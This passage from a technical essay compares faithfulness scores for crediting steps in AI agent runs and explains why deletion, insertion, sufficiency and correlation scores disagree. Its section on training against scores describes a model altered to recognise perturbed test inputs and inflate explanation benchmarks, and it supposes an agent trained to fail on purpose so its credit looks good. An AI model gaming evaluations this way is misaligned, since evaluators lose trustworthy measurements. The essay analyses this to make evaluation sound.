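The removal rule can change which credit wins even when the score stays the same. Suppose the evaluator replays recorded actions, and the recorded order already contains the product code as typed text. The run then needs only the login. P's insertion area rises to 0.80 because the run works as soon as A enters, while Q's stays at 0.60. P now wins on insertion as well as deletion, although neither credit has changed. An evaluator who computed deletion by one rule and insertion by another could mistake the effect of the rules for a difference between the scores.

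*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds the rule into its definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful only with respect to a stated family of interventions, whose effects it must predict to within a stated tolerance. The definition also requires that developers have trained the model on the altered inputs or otherwise prepared it for them. For agents, this would mean training on transcripts with missing steps. Few evaluators of ordinary agents could meet that condition, but it explains why two removal rules can disagree. If the agent can handle the gaps left by one rule but not the other, the drop measured under the second rule reflects the agent's difficulty with the gap.

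The result of an evaluation also depends on where the evaluator intervenes. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests importance scores for features inside a language model by changing the strength of one feature at a time. The scores agreed better with the measured effects when the change applied only to the last token, which was the one the scores described, than when it applied to every token.

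Comprehensiveness results depend on the cut-off, as P beats Q at $k=1$ but ties with it at $k=2$. Averaging over several values of $k$ helps only if everyone uses the same values. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) averages over the top one to five tokens for short contexts and over the top 1% to 5% for long ones. This sensibly limits computation, but five tokens are 25% of a 20-token context, so the two averages test very different depths of a ranking. Likewise, when agent runs differ in length, a cut-off set as a fixed number of steps can favour a different method from one set as a fixed share of steps.

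Scores that treat the size of credits differently can disagree about whether P or Q is better, even when they use the same reference values. Against the Shapley values, P has the higher Pearson correlation, but Q has the higher rank correlation, which counts P's large credit for the login as only one rank.

Scores can also disagree because some tests measure the size of an effect and others measure its direction. In the study of features inside a language model, the importance scores had a correlation of 0.256 with the size of the measured effects and −0.054 with their direction. The weights of a simple linear classifier had a correlation of 0.410 with direction. Someone who tested only direction would call the importance scores useless, while someone who tested only size would find a modest association, and both would be right about what they measured.

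The four other causes can't explain why deletion and insertion disagree about P and Q, because the success probabilities are exact and both areas use the same removal rule, cover every $k$, and depend only on order. The remaining difference is what the two areas test about the credit.

### Three kinds of claim

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) calls two criteria rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model, one input and one pair of explanations, each criterion ranks a different explanation strictly higher. P and Q show that the deletion and insertion areas are rank-non-equivalent for agent runs.

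Their proof uses a model with four input features that scores 20 on the complete input. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They then compare three sets of importance values, computing sufficiency and comprehensiveness from the top two features.

| Importance of features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
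|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on exactly one criterion. The first matches all the single-feature effects perfectly but scores worst on the other two criteria. The cut-off and the method of removal are the same throughout, there is no noise, and adding a feature never lowers the model's score. Better measurement therefore couldn't remove these reversals in ranking. The proof shows that such reversals can happen, but not how common they are in practice.

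Shanklin and colleagues trace the differences to three choices behind every criterion: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response to them, and how to combine the responses into one number. They rewrite eight published criteria in these terms and sort them into three families.

- Correspondence criteria test whether the importance values predict or follow the measured changes. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation belong here, and so does rank correlation with step effects.
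- Dependence criteria test whether disturbing the credited features changes the result. Comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve belong here, along with the deletion area for agents.
- Retained-support criteria test whether the credited features are enough alone, or whether the result survives when an evaluator disturbs the others. Sufficiency and the insertion area belong here.

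One view is that faithfulness doesn't determine which score to use. An explanation has to be accurate about the model, but a list of important features could mean either that the prediction depends on these features or that they are enough to produce it. One of these claims can be true of a model while the other is false. On this view, the evaluator should choose the score that tests the claim people will use the explanation to make.

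Their main case is the notice in which a US lender must state its principal reasons for refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

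This seems to favour individual effects, but Shanklin and colleagues also give a counterexample. If a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one alone changes nothing, so each has an individual effect of zero. The same problem arose with the two sources of the product code. The purpose of the notice therefore helps to rule out some choices but doesn't select a single formula.

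### Different claims or unreliable scores?

The scores may instead disagree because they are poor measurements. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known case for this explanation. Tomsett's group trained one image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and computed heat maps for all 10,000 test images. They compared four methods and an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the classifier.

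They scored the maps in three ways. Two measured how the classifier's confidence fell as they replaced pixels, one starting with the most relevant pixels and the other with the least relevant. The third was the correlation between each pixel's relevance and the drop in confidence from replacing that pixel alone. They replaced pixels with either the dataset's average colour or a random colour.

To measure reliability, they treated each image as a judge that ranks the methods, and computed Krippendorff's alpha:

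$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that the methods rank identically on every image, and 0 means that the rankings are random. The highest value was 0.48, below a common threshold of 0.65. Including the edge detector raised this value because its rank was more consistent than those of the real methods, and without it the highest value was 0.37. For the single-pixel correlation, alpha was between 0.04 and 0.18.

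They also correlated pairs of scores across images, separately for each method. A good map gets a *low* score when the least relevant pixels are removed first, so for some pairs perfect agreement would be a correlation of −1.

| Pair of scores | Range over the five methods | Perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first, average colour and random colour | 0.57 to 0.77 | 1 |
| Single-pixel correlation and most relevant first | 0.00 to 0.34 | 1 |
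| Single-pixel correlation and least relevant first | −0.22 to −0.09 | −1 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first | 0.11 to 0.77 | −1 |

The last row is the most striking, since maps that did well on one score tended to do badly on the other. This may be because some images are easier to disrupt than others, whichever pixels the evaluator replaces. Such an image raises both scores, but a higher value is better on one score and worse on the other.

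A low alpha means that the best method varies between images, which could be noise or a real difference, so these figures are weaker evidence against the scores than they look. One method may suit pictures of frogs and another pictures of ships, and an accurate score would then rank the methods differently from image to image. Tomsett's group did not measure whether a score repeats on the same image, because their methods and classifier were deterministic. Agents are not deterministic, so an evaluator can and should measure this. A ranking of credit methods is unreliable if it changes between two sets of executions of the same run, but it may be correct if it changes only from one run to another.

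Shanklin's group would also predict some of the disagreement. Replacing the least relevant pixels first keeps the most relevant ones until last, so it tests whether the pixels that remain are enough to support the output. Replacing the most relevant pixels first tests how much the output depends on them. The overall rankings of the methods were opposite on these two scores.

Other results better support the charge of unreliability. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, using a random colour instead of the average one changed which method ranked first. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, the edge detector was among the best methods, apparently because painting over large areas of plain colour removes little that the classifier needs. An evaluator who trusted that score could prefer a map that does not depend on the classifier at all. Tomsett and colleagues present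 their findings as an illustration from one model and one task, and say they do not apply to such scores in general. Sarpong and Commey go further, describing the result as showing that the top method on one metric is "often ranked lowest by another".

Later image studies adopted the approach. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) combines alpha with rank correlations between scores, and *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes changes to classifier training that are meant to make the rankings more consistent. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) reuses two of the reliability tests and notes that a reliable score need not be valid. For example, a score that always favoured credit for the longest step in a run would be perfectly repeatable but useless for judging whether the credit was correct.

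A much larger comparison found more mixed results. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 explanation methods to four models that process scanned documents, using eight datasets and 17 metrics. The area over the perturbation curve, sufficiency and faithfulness correlation ranked the methods in similar orders. Each belongs to a different family of metrics, so criteria that test different claims can still agree on which methods are generally good.

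Saifullah and colleagues found that infidelity did not correlate with any other faithfulness metric, even faithfulness correlation, which belongs to the same family. Neither infidelity nor a metric called monotonicity showed statistically significant differences between most methods, and they conclude that both metrics are unreliable in this setting. Their version of infidelity adds random noise to the inputs instead of removing chosen sets of features, so the finding may not apply to the version for sets of steps.

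Both readings are therefore right about different cases. Only Shanklin and colleagues' thesis explains reversals under exact measurement, as in the purchase run, the flight run and their own proof. It can't justify a score that fails to repeat or that gives every method about the same result. Their account also covers prediction models, whose score an evaluator can read directly, whereas an agent's success probability is always an estimate, so evaluators of agents have to test whether a score repeats before they argue about claims.

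Another test is to compare runs that have alternative routes with runs that have only one. If alternative routes cause deletion and insertion to rank credit methods differently, these reversals should be more common in runs with such routes and should recur with new executions. If the reversals are equally common in runs with a single route, that would suggest mistakes in the credit, as with P and Q, or a weakness in the measurement.

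### Training a method on the scores

The disagreement becomes more serious when developers use a score as a training target, because a method then learns to produce whatever scores well. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a network called AHA to produce heat maps with a small deletion area and a large insertion area. Sorting puts each pixel either inside or outside the top $k$, so the paper replaces it with a smooth approximation in which a pixel can be partly inside. Small changes in the map then produce small changes in the areas, which makes ordinary gradient training possible.

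They tested AHA on 50,000 ImageNet images and compared it with other methods, including TIS, which removes subsets of an image's patches, and MDA, which optimizes the metrics separately for each image. The last column gives the average drop in the classifier's confidence after multiplying the image by the heat map, and a lower value is better.

| Method | Optimized on the metrics | Deletion area | Insertion area | Average drop |
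|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | No | 0.1420 | 0.6381 | 11.2% |
| MDA | Yes, for each image | 0.1556 | 0.6112 | 48.7% |
| AHA | Yes, in training | 0.1381 | 0.6112 | 15.9% |
| AHA with three extra steps per image | Yes, in both ways | 0.1215 | 0.6485 | 12.5% |

Without the extra steps, AHA beat TIS on deletion but lost to it on insertion, even though AHA's training gave the two areas equal weight. MDA had the same insertion area as AHA, but its average drop was more than four times that of TIS. The areas depend only on the order of the pixels, while the average drop depends on the sizes of their values, so a map can score well on the areas even if the sizes are poorly chosen. This may not fully explain MDA's result, because MDA adjusts sizes as well as order.

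To keep training from exploiting the score, Schinagl and colleagues ranked regions of varying size instead of individual pixels and penalized isolated peaks. Ranking individual pixels would have let the network find tiny patterns that happen to confuse the classifier. The researchers report that two other perturbation metrics and a segmentation benchmark confirm AHA's advantage, but the segmentation benchmark measures agreement with an object's outline, which tests only plausibility.

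A score can also improve without any change in the explanations. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, did this by altering the model. They trained a detector to recognize whether a text was complete, contained only the highlighted words, or was missing them. The altered model returned the original prediction for complete texts. It gave the predicted label full confidence when only the highlighted words remained and zero confidence when they were missing.

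On film reviews, altering the model raised comprehensiveness for attention-based highlights from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the model's accuracy on complete reviews. For randomly chosen highlights, comprehensiveness rose from 0.01 to 0.65, while LIME, the best of the methods tested, reached 0.38 with the unaltered model. The alteration works because a text with missing words is easy to recognize, and a transcript with missing steps probably is too. A developer who trained an agent and its credit method together could produce an agent that gives up whenever a highly credited step is absent, and the credit would then look excellent on a deletion curve.

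A method can also get the best score without training. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that anyone who can compute a metric can search for the explanation that maximizes it. For agents, credit set equal to the measured removal effects has a perfect rank correlation with those effects unless they are all tied, so the correlation no longer tests anything. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) uses such searches deliberately to optimize sufficiency and comprehensiveness, averaged over several explanation sizes.

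Searching for a high score is fine when the score is exactly what the developer needs, as when they want the shortest working version of a run. Problems arise when the score is a proxy for something else. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) explains that researchers validate a score on the methods that exist at the time. Once others build methods to raise the score, it may no longer track the quality it was meant to measure.

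El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of this problem, where further optimization is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that the form depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large. The purchase run shows a simple version of the weak form. Every order that starts with the login has the best deletion area, so training on that area cannot teach a method to move the help page down. The flight run shows a simple version of the strong form if the developer wanted to shorten the run, because improving the deletion area from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the insertion area from 0.7 to 0.5.

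A separate check should therefore have different weaknesses from the training target. Insertion and sufficiency share most of their weaknesses when they use the same $k$ and the same rule. For credit trained on areas from replayed actions, a stronger check would use new runs, let the agent continue afresh, and test the sizes of the credits as well as their order. The developer should choose this check before training and not use it to select among trained versions, since selection is also a form of optimization.

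### Choosing a score for a use

To find steps whose loss breaks a run, an evaluator should use comprehensiveness for small $k$, or the first part of the deletion curve. P is the better credit here because it puts the login first. The removal rule should match the loss the evaluator is worried about. For example, if a website might stop responding, the evaluator should have the agent continue without that site but with its other tools. Removing steps one at a time can miss both steps of a redundant pair, so the evaluator should also remove steps in groups.

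Sufficiency is the score to use for compressing a run, preferably reported as the smallest $k$ at which the shortened run succeeds almost as often as the full one. Q needs two steps and P needs three. The shortened run has to be tested under the conditions in which people will use it. For example, a script that replays fixed clicks can omit the steps where the agent looked up a code, but notes for a new agent have to include them. In the flight run, steps 1 and 2 are the best choice despite their poor deletion area.

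An evaluator should use rank correlation when the scores rank steps for a person to inspect, and the reference should match the person's question. If the person wants to know which single change would have altered the outcome, the reference should be the effect of replacing each step. If they want to see everything that helped, including steps that served as backups for each other, Shapley values are better. People rarely read a whole ranking, so the evaluator should also report how many of the important steps are among the few that the person will read. For a failed run, the equivalent test is whether replacing those few steps makes the run succeed.

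If credits are used to set the size of rewards, they should be evaluated with a correspondence score that takes their sizes into account. Infidelity does this, but deletion, insertion and rank correlation do not. However, whether infidelity favours P or Q depends on how many steps the evaluator removes together. Infidelity also penalizes baseline shifts, even though these don't change the expected training update.

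For rewards, a more suitable test is to restore the run to one point, try several actions, and compare the differences between their credits with the differences between their measured success rates. Multiplying all the credits by one constant does little harm in the basic policy-gradient update, since a smaller learning rate can compensate, but a multiplier that varies from step to step changes which decisions the agent learns most about. The developer should then train with the credit and compare the result with training on uniform credit and on the same credits shuffled among the steps. If the shuffled credits train the agent equally well, the gain came from the spread of reward sizes and not from which steps received them.
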